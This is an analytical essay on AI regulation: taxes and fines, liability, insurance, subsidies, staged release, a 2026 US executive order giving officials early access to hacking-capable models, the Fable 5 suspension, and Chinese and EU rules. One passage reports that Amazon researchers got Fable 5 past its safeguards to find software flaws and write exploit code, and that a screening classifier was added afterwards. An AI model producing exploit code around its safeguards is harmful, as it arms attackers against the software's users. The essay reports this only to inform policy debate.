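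Setting such a charge correctly is hard. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, warned that the damage from pollution is rarely easy to value in money. They proposed choosing an acceptable standard and adjusting the charge until polluters met it. This works for a river because officials can measure the pollution every month, but a government can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out whether its charge was too low.

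To stop a race, a charge has to outweigh the advantage of a head start, even if that makes it larger than the harm to bystanders. If bystanders lost only 15, a charge of 15 would leave a developer that skips testing with 45, compared with 40 for one that tests. Both developers would skip because skipping also takes 30 in sales from the rival, even though the tests cost 10 and prevent accidents costing 35.

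Most proposals to tax AI have aims other than changing how developers test, release or share information about their models. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests a tax on each task that a firm automates, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) would tax the word fragments that models process. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" in 2025 to help displaced workers. A Minnesota law passed that year charges very large data centres an annual fee for energy conservation. Under any of these measures, a developer would pay the same whether or not it tested its models. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the revenue from such taxes can still reduce harm indirectly, for example by paying for a public testing institute.

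### A charge or a fixed requirement?

A government could require developers to test each model for ten weeks, or it could charge them for each week they fall short. If it knew exactly what testing cost, it could get the same result either way. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when the government is unsure about companies' costs.

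Suppose officials expect the first week of testing to cost a company 1, the second 2, and so on, but the true cost of every week is either 4 higher or 4 lower. If the government charges 10 for each week of testing the company skips, the company tests for 6 weeks when costs are high and 14 when they are low. If the government instead requires ten weeks of testing, the company tests for ten weeks in both cases.

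| Benefit of an extra week | Best length of testing | Average loss under the charge | Average loss under the ten-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 6 or 14 weeks | 0 | 8 |
| 10 at week ten, falling by 5 each week | 9.3 or 10.7 weeks | 33.3 | 1.3 |

In the first row, every week of testing prevents the same amount of harm, so it makes sense to test less when tests are expensive. In the second, stopping at six weeks misses a lot of danger and continuing to fourteen adds nothing useful. Weitzman's general result is

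advantage of the charge = variance of costs × (c − b) ÷ 2c²,

where c is how fast the cost of an extra week rises and b is how fast its benefit falls. The charge is better if c is larger than b.

Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, applied Weitzman's reasoning to greenhouse gases and found that a tax brought several times the net benefits of a fixed limit. One year's emissions add little to the gas already in the air, so a tax that allows somewhat too much in one year does little damage. With AI, harm may jump once a model is able to, for example, disable a power grid, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can reverse the release. In that case Weitzman's result favours a fixed requirement, while a charge is better suited to everyday errors whose harm rises gradually.

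This argument assumes that the government knows roughly where the dangerous level is, since a fixed requirement set at the wrong level can also do harm. It also assumes a constant tax rate. A tax that rose steeply as a model became more dangerous could have much the same effect as a limit.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some industries can't switch back.

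In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would happen after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

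Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because a disaster would be worse if the technology had become more powerful, and waiting sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Left alone, firms adopt too early because they count only their own share of the damage. The tax that corrects this in a given industry, as a share of its output, is

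chance of a disaster × yearly rate of arrival × chance of being stuck × (damage to society − damage to the firm) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology).

If a disaster would cost society four times an industry's output and the firm twice its output, the tax starts at 71% of output, assuming 2.6% growth and a 4% discount rate. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one has fallen to about 8% and the tax to 30%.

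A single tax rate for all industries is much less useful, since it can delay adoption but can't change which industries adopt first. If social media companies profit greatly from AI-generated disinformation and bear little of the damage to democracy, they would be among the first to adopt the technology even with the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on a single rate by keeping the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen. Combining this limit with a tax works better than either alone.

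The economists assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. They acknowledge that if people learn mainly from use, a few early experiments may be worth the risk. They also study the firms that adopt AI rather than the race between the firms that build it, so their result supports limits on risky uses more strongly than any particular rule on developers' tests.

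### When a developer can't pay for the harm

Liability makes a developer pay damages after its model has hurt someone. The prospect of paying should make the developer careful in advance, but only if it can afford them.

Suppose a model would earn 100 and has a 10% chance of causing 2,000 in harm. The expected harm is 200, so the developer should not release the model. But if the developer can pay at most 100, it expects to pay only 10 and releases the model. Raising the damages to 20,000 would not change its decision.

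Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed adding compulsory testing to liability. In their model, a developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and a more novel algorithm has more uncertain effects. A trial with a small group of users then reveals the harm. If the trial shows that the AI model in the example would cause 2,000 in harm, the developer has no reason to release it, because it would lose everything it earned, even though it could not pay for all the harm.

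When trials were cheap, this combination came close to the best possible outcome without requiring developers to get permission before a release. Official approval alone did worse. It stopped harmful releases, but developers still designed algorithms that were too risky because the developers ignored most of the harm to others.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a later version of the same work, reaches a different conclusion. In its model, developers are sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, which can't observe how optimistic they are, and some uncertainty remains after a trial. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 10% expects to pay 20, so it releases the model even if it could pay the full 2,000. An advance tax could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs. Developers would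 pretend to be more pessimistic than they were, because pessimists would pay less tax.

The best policy in this version has two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the model to a trial with a set number of users. It then uses the results to approve or withdraw the model. A tax could reproduce this policy only by taking the revenue of any developer that departed from the plan, which would effectively ban such departures.

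The 2026 result depends heavily on whose beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their model can't show what happens when the regulator is too pessimistic. It includes only one developer, so it leaves out any race between developers. It also assumes the algorithm has already been designed, so it doesn't address the earlier worry that approval encourages overly risky designs. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when courts can measure the damage, developers can pay for it and disagreement about the risk is small. These conditions fit harm from a chatbot's bad advice much better than harm from a catastrophic cyberattack.

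### Insurance and AI liability laws

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay in advance for harm they couldn't afford later. An insurer that covered the full 2,000 in the example would have to charge about 200 for the untested model, so the developer would not release it. The insurer could charge much less for a model that had passed good tests, and it could lose money if it misjudged the tests.

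Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI developers, however. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there is little history of AI catastrophes. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators buy private insurance and must all contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, up to a legal cap. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar fund could have the same effect on AI developers, though if their liability were capped, the public would still bear losses above the cap.

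The most important new liability law is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or damages their property, without proving that the maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one. But the directive protects only individuals, so a company could not use it to claim compensation if an escaped model attacked its systems. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

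American liability law is mostly older and varies by state. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective designs. Both resemble safety measures more than the taxes on automation do, because by testing their models, developers can reduce the damages they expect to pay.

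Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. He attributes the drop to uncertainty about the law, which suggests that clear rules might do less damage. The figure doesn't show whether the lost inventions were worth their risks. In another paper, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations. The disagreement with the 2026 model is largely about whether developers judge the risk correctly and can pay if they are wrong.

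### Rewarding careful developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared punishment and reward in a race like the one in their earlier model, where careful work spreads only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. In the new model, careful developers can slow down careless rivals, for example by refusing to work with them, and speed up careful ones by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also somewhat slows the developer that takes it.

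Punishment usually reduced careless work more than rewards did, even when it slowed the punisher as much as the rival. If it was strong enough to stop both of them, careful developers could hold out against careless ones once the chance of a setback exceeded 33%. Rewards did better only if they were large and sped up the rival much more than they slowed the giver. In one such case, a reward that added 3 to the rival's speed and took 1.5 from the giver's lowered the threshold to 44%.

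When the risk was low, efficient punishment suppressed fast work that would have benefited the developers, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and punishment once it is clearly high. As in their earlier work, they don't count outsiders' losses, so their advice is much weaker for AI models that can hurt outsiders.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* describes a compromise that punishes developers for working unsafely only if they had promised to work safely. The compromise greatly reduced careless work where it was a problem, without hindering low-risk innovation. California's fines for breaking a safety framework are similar, except that large developers must publish one.

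A government that uses subsidies to encourage testing has to pay more than the tests cost. In the two-developer game, a tax credit for half the cost of testing would reduce the gain from skipping tests from 20 to 15, and a credit for the full cost would still leave it at 10. To change the outcome, the government would have to pay each developer more than 20 for tests that cost 10. An effective fine requires only enforcement. Tax credits are therefore more useful for safety research that helps every developer, which companies tend to underfund because their rivals share the benefit.

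Governments can also pay private regulators to inspect AI companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways to do this. A bounty pays the regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, while a "vigilant incentive" pays them unless they miss it. Bounties made the market unstable, because inspectors who deter carelessness would have nothing left to catch and would lose their income. The vigilant incentive avoids this problem, but somebody has to discover what the inspectors missed, so the government still needs capable staff of its own.

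Governments are also large customers. An agency could buy AI services only from developers that let outsiders test their models before release, and officials could introduce this condition through ordinary purchasing rules. It would change the outcome of the game if the contracts were worth more than 20 to each developer. It would have little influence on a developer that sells nothing to the government, and a future administration could quietly drop it.

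### How large are the fines?

A fine should be large compared with what a company gains by breaking the rule. The table applies California's maximum of $1 million per violation and the EU's 3% of turnover to two companies.

| Company's annual revenue | Time it takes to earn $1 million | Time it takes to earn 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | About 18 hours | 11 days |
| $20 billion | About 26 minutes | 11 days |

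Suppose the larger company could gain about $83 million, 5% of one month's revenue, by skipping tests and releasing early. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if California discovered every violation. California could find several violations in one case, but it would need more than 80 to cancel the gain. The European maximum of $600 million would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 14%, though a regulator may impose a much smaller fine.

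*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulated companies, users and a regulator from 64 different starting points. When rewards and penalties were both weak, the system always ended in non-cooperation, even if cooperation was the initial norm. However, the simulation was about misinformation, not testing before release.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the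 fine. There was no such rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

One explanation is that parents felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that parents didn't know how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Both explanations could apply to AI developers. A company that feared a public scandal or a court order may worry less about skipping a test once it learns that the penalty is $1 million.

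The experiment doesn't show that fines generally fail, since a fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time. It also covered only ten centres in one city, and companies may feel less guilt than parents to begin with. Fines might still affect their researchers, because it is harder to object to a skipped test if management can reply that the company has paid for it.

For some activities, governments want companies to be able to pay a charge and continue. A factory that pays for all the damage its smoke causes may keep producing, since its goods are worth more than the damage. Releasing an untested model that might cause a catastrophe is different, because no later payment would make the release acceptable. Companies are most likely to treat a charge on such a release as permission to break the rule if the charge is small and predictable, and if they may continue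 once they have paid.

Governments can raise the fine for repeated violations, as New York does, or order a company to withdraw a model until it has finished the required tests. They can also require the company to admit the breach publicly, which makes it harder for the company to describe the fine as an ordinary business cost.

### Who can afford to pay, and what moves

A flat charge favours rich companies, as a flat audit fee does. A developer that earns $20 billion a year could pay $30 million each time to release a model before testing is finished, while a much smaller rival would have to wait. A charge that rises with revenue would reduce this advantage but depart from Pigou's principle that companies should pay the same amount for the same harm.

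Companies also respond to a tax by changing whatever the government measures. A tax on computing power gives them a reason to train models abroad. A charge on release may lead them to call a wide release a "preview" or keep the model for internal use. If the government taxes only untested models, a developer can run one easy test and call the model tested, so the law has to define which tests count.

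Subsidies make a developer's work more visible to the government, because a company that wants a tax credit has to show what it has done. It will also be tempted to exaggerate. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could claim much of its ordinary product work as safety research.

A refundable deposit would combine some of the advantages of both. Each developer would pay a deposit before release and get it back after proving that it had completed the required tests. In the two-developer game, a deposit of 25 produces the same payoffs as a fine of 25 that the government always enforces, so both developers test. But with a deposit, the developer has to prove that it tested, and the government only has to detect the release, which is public. The government would also already hold the money if the developer later went bankrupt. Like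 other rules triggered by public release, a deposit would not cover models that developers keep in-house.

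## Limits on when, where and to whom a model is released

A time and place restriction can set a model's release date without forbidding the release, whereas a fine or a deposit leaves the date to the developer. Smoking rules often work in a similar way. A smoker who can step outside for a cigarette has little reason to light one secretly indoors. An AI developer also has less reason to hide a model's abilities from officials if it can sell the model in a month than if it can never sell it.

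| Limit | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The developer holds the model back for a set time | The 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order, which are voluntary |
| Notice before release | The developer tells officials that a model is coming | The EU's notification duty for the largest models |
| Restricted group of users | Only chosen people or organisations get access | Claude Mythos 5, for approved American organisations |
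| Limit by sector or setting | A use is legal in some places but not in others | The EU's ban on AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Controlled test environment | A company tries out a system under official supervision | The "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act |

These limits affect competition differently. A compulsory wait for every developer removes the head start that one could gain by skipping tests, as in the two-developer game. A rule that requires only notice leaves that head start intact, because developers can still release whenever they like. Restricting who can use a model gives some customers a new advantage over others, since a security firm with early access can offer services that its competitors can't.

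Sandboxes reveal more about companies' practices. A company that follows the agreed plan and the officials' guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, although it must still pay for any damage, so it can show officials an unfinished product at little legal risk. Sandboxes suit a company building a tool for hospitals better than a frontier developer, whose model has thousands of uses, too many for one trial to cover.

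### Staged release before governments took an interest

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release delays access only until somebody else can build the same model. Two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 before OpenAI did, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

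Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although no law required it to. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations and grew to about 200. Anthropic has said that the model found thousands of vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

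The defenders' head start probably lasted only months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put one leading Chinese open-weight model about eight months behind the American frontier in May. In July, CAISI judged another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap is similar for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could become available for anyone to download between about October and December 2026. Expanding the programme from 50 to 200 organisations protected more systems in that time, but it also gave thieves more places to steal access from.

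### What Executive Order 14409 contains

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

A classified benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

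The other is a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- hand a covered model to federal officials as much as 30 days ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public gets the model after the partners do, and the order doesn't specify how long that takes.

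The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's designation would need some other legal ground to challenge it.

EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the 90-day window in an earlier draft would slow releases. It calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. An editor's note to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, so the companies seem to have gained little besides the shorter window.

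According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks.

### Does a 30-day window delay releases?

David Sacks has argued that giving the government access to a model for 30 days need not delay its release. He is right if officials can test the model while its developer is still preparing to launch it. The table shows what would have happened to three earlier releases if the government had received each model when the developer's staff first used it.

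| Model | Time from internal use to first release | Extra delay with 30 days | Extra delay with 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 days | None | 48 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 27 days | At most 3 days | At most 63 days |

On these figures the shorter window costs almost nothing, while the 90-day version would have held back two of the three models by weeks.

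Giving officials Mythos Preview on the same day as Anthropic's staff would have avoided the delay, but they would have tested an early version that differed from the model partners got six weeks later. If the government insisted on testing the final version, every day of testing would delay the release. A sensible compromise would be to start with an early version and use the last week or so before release to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

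The window also has no minimum length. The order says "up to 30 days", so a developer that offered five days would still comply. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which is close to the longest access that outside testers get now. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A guaranteed minimum of 30 days would therefore improve testing a great deal, especially if it also applied to independent testers, since the order gives the time only to the government.

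A fixed time limit can also lead officials to rush their work. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved in the United States in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Staff at the drug agency disputed the finding using their own data, so the evidence is suggestive but not settled. AI testers would be similarly tempted to stop at day 30 with a worrying result still unexplained. A better rule would let them extend the window if they could name the result that needed more work, and end it early if they had finished.

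### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Both were offline three days later.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

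A report from Amazon prompted the US government's directive. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

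Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but there is some independent support for it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. But it also cites an anonymous White House official, who told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours before turning to export controls. The government has not published its evidence, so the public record favours Anthropic but does not settle the matter.

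Anthropic may also have contributed to the alarm. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Alex Stamos, a security expert who opposed the ban, partly blamed the company for promoting Mythos as far beyond every other model. His criticism is fair, but if frank warnings about a model's dangers make a government more likely to shut it down, developers would have a reason to write milder ones.

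The episode led Anthropic to add a safeguard to Fable 5, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, ordinary users have more requests blocked in return for a small gain in security. The order could work only because Anthropic had not published the model's weights.

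### Voluntary on paper

Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

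The administration meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company offered the model only to a small group of customers for about two weeks. So within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, two leading developers had released models on terms set by the government.

The order's clause restricts only what officials may do under that section, so it didn't prevent this. Commerce relied on export law instead. Its letter required export licences before Anthropic could offer the models to any foreign person, as National Law Review explains. Commerce never published the letter in the Federal Register. *License To Model*, a law firm article published by Mondaq, describes the framework as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

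Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Most open-source developers had not seen the draft, although a wait before release matters most for them because they can't recall their models.

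By mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. That last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release. In December the White House announced new milestones for AI developers, but according to CNA these concerned the September Accord.

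"De facto licensing" is a good description of June 2026, when the government could withdraw a model and then approve its return. It describes the months since less well, because the September Accord relied on companies policing themselves. Crowell & Moring read that as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. In one respect, though, the framework is harder on developers than an ordinary licence, because they can't count on having criteria they can read, an answer by a certain date or a way to appeal against a refusal, all of which licence applicants usually have.

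In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The administration's best defence is that writing a rule can take years, while a dangerous model may need attention the same day. This urgency justifies an emergency power, but not keeping the criteria secret for months afterwards.

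The Atlantic Council proposes allowing emergency orders only with a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours. The orders would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government's testers if that information can trigger a shutdown. Companies that find flaws in a business partner's model, as Amazon has, may also hesitate to report a minor flaw if doing so could take the model away from millions of users, including their own customers.

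### Who gets access first

If a developer releases a hacking model only to a selected group of defenders, the group's repairs to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, even those without access to the model. Defenders outside the group remain exposed if the flaw is in their own custom software or if they install updates slowly.

The government seems to have anticipated this problem, since its order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In practice, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to DW. The government may have had good reasons to start with them, since a security firm can use the model for many clients. But it has not published its criteria for choosing partners,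 as De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

Early access is also worth money. If two security firms compete for a bank's business and only one can search the bank's systems with Mythos 5, the other may lose the contract however good its staff are. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners raised a similar commercial problem, but a company, unlike a government, can't threaten its customers with export controls.

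The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that such a process invites political favouritism. The worry is reasonable given the government's history with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court when Commerce shut down its models. Nothing published shows that the dispute influenced the June order, but without criteria to compare the decision with, Commerce can't easily prove that it didn't.

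Published criteria and an open application process would reduce both problems. The government could, for example, admit any organisation that maintains widely used software or runs critical infrastructure and meets a stated security standard. Rejected applicants would know why they were turned down, though some unsuitable organisations would get in.

### Developers outside the window

A 30-day wait would cut a lead of six to eight months over Chinese open-weight models by between an eighth and a sixth, and a 90-day wait would cut it by between three-eighths and half. If every American model came out 30 days later, the lead would shrink once and then stay the same. American developers could keep using their new models internally during the wait, so their research wouldn't have to slow down.

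Critics argued that the Fable 5 shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The release dates only weakly support this. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in mid-June, within days of the shutdown, so it must have trained the model before then. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, but it came out on 16 July, probably also too soon for the shutdown to have affected its training much.

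The shutdown is more likely to have damaged customers' trust in American developers. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. A European business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer a model it can download and keep. Restrictions by nationality may therefore move users towards models that no regulator can withdraw. A waiting period doesn't have this effect if it ends before anyone depends on the model.

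### How China and the European Union do it

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required a security assessment before the public release of services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Companies must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Research and internal use are exempt.

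The assessment is mainly about content, so a model could pass and still be very useful for hacking. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values". Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Their model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list, which it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those on another, which it is supposed to answer.

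The measures set no overall time limit for the assessment, and the first companies waited a long time. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the public until the end of August. Approvals then became routine, and the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Chinese developers have continued to release models quickly, so compulsory review before release evidently doesn't stop an industry from competing. A review of dangerous capabilities may not be as quick, because checking a chatbot's answers to a list of questions is easier than finding out whether it can break into a power grid.

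The European Union requires notice of some models but doesn't require permission to release them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations or the provider knows that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this notice can be due well before release, and the requirement applies even if they haven't chosen a release date. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the day the model goes on the market. They may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if they are acting in good faith and send an interim version first.

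| | US order | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | NSA designation, based on hacking ability | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Training compute, or designation by the Commission |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Assessment before public launch | Notice within two weeks, report by the day of release |
| Can officials stop a release in advance? | Not under the order | Yes | No, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
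| Are the criteria public? | No | Largely | Yes |

The European system does little to slow a race, because a developer can send its report and release the model on the same day. Officials who find a problem in the report then have to act after customers have the model, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. The early notice is more useful, because the AI Office can use it to decide what to ask about while there is still time. There is still little evidence of how well either duty works.

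Chinese developers can read the standard they have to meet, but American developers can't read theirs. However, companies can train their models for the test if the standard is public. De Mooy suggests avoiding this problem with an approach based on older export controls. For decades the US government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so that companies knew which products the rules covered, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the level of hacking ability or computing power that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

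### Can a secret framework create a norm?

People can enforce a rule without police if everyone can read it, as they do with a "No Smoking" sign. Customers, employees and journalists can't read the White House framework, so they can't criticise a developer for ignoring its terms.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the practice to spread between companies. In the example of five developers, each starts testing only after seeing enough others do so. If participation in the framework is confidential, a hesitant developer can't tell how many rivals have joined. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have at least seen a draft, and a few large companies can learn a good deal about each other from officials and shared staff. Smaller and open-source developers are much less likely to learn what the others accept.

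The public part of the arrangement may become a norm, though. The order says that developers of the strongest hacking models should give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Within weeks, the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for that period. After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them, so a rival that gave no access would now have to explain why.

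It is harder to tell whether companies comply because of what they expect from one another or because they fear the government. De Mooy thinks the developers probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. If that is the main reason, the practice could end as soon as an administration lost interest in enforcing it, and smaller developers would have learned only to stay on good terms with officials. Publishing the framework would help show which motive matters more, because outsiders could then see whether companies followed it without pressure from Washington.

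## Licences and bans

In June 2026 the US government used export law to take Claude Fable 5 off the market. The review framework that officials wrote afterwards is voluntary and unpublished. Congress could replace both with a law that openly defines when a developer may not train or release a model. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in late 2026, which differ in what they forbid and in who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

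### Four kinds of prohibition

| Prohibition | What it forbids | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Particular applications, whichever model they run on | The legislature writes the list and a regulator applies it | Proof that a company does what the list forbids | In court, against the penalty |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Release, and sometimes internal use, of a model whose risk is too high | The developer first, then an official or a court | Test results and expert judgement about that model | In court, before or after the order takes effect |
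| Licence | Training or releasing any covered model without permission | An agency, in advance | What the developer submits, plus the agency's own tests | Against a refusal, while the model stays off the market |
| Ban on a line of development | Building a type of system at all | The legislature | Arguments about what such systems could do, since none may exist yet | A constitutional challenge or a change in the law |

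A licensing requirement and a ban on dangerous releases differ most when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. Suppose tests clear 80 models out of 100, show that 5 are too dangerous and leave 15 in doubt. A ban stops only the 5, because the government has to show that a model is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, so the 15 doubtful models are stopped too. If 2 of those 15 are dangerous, licensing keeps both off the market but also holds back 13 harmless ones.

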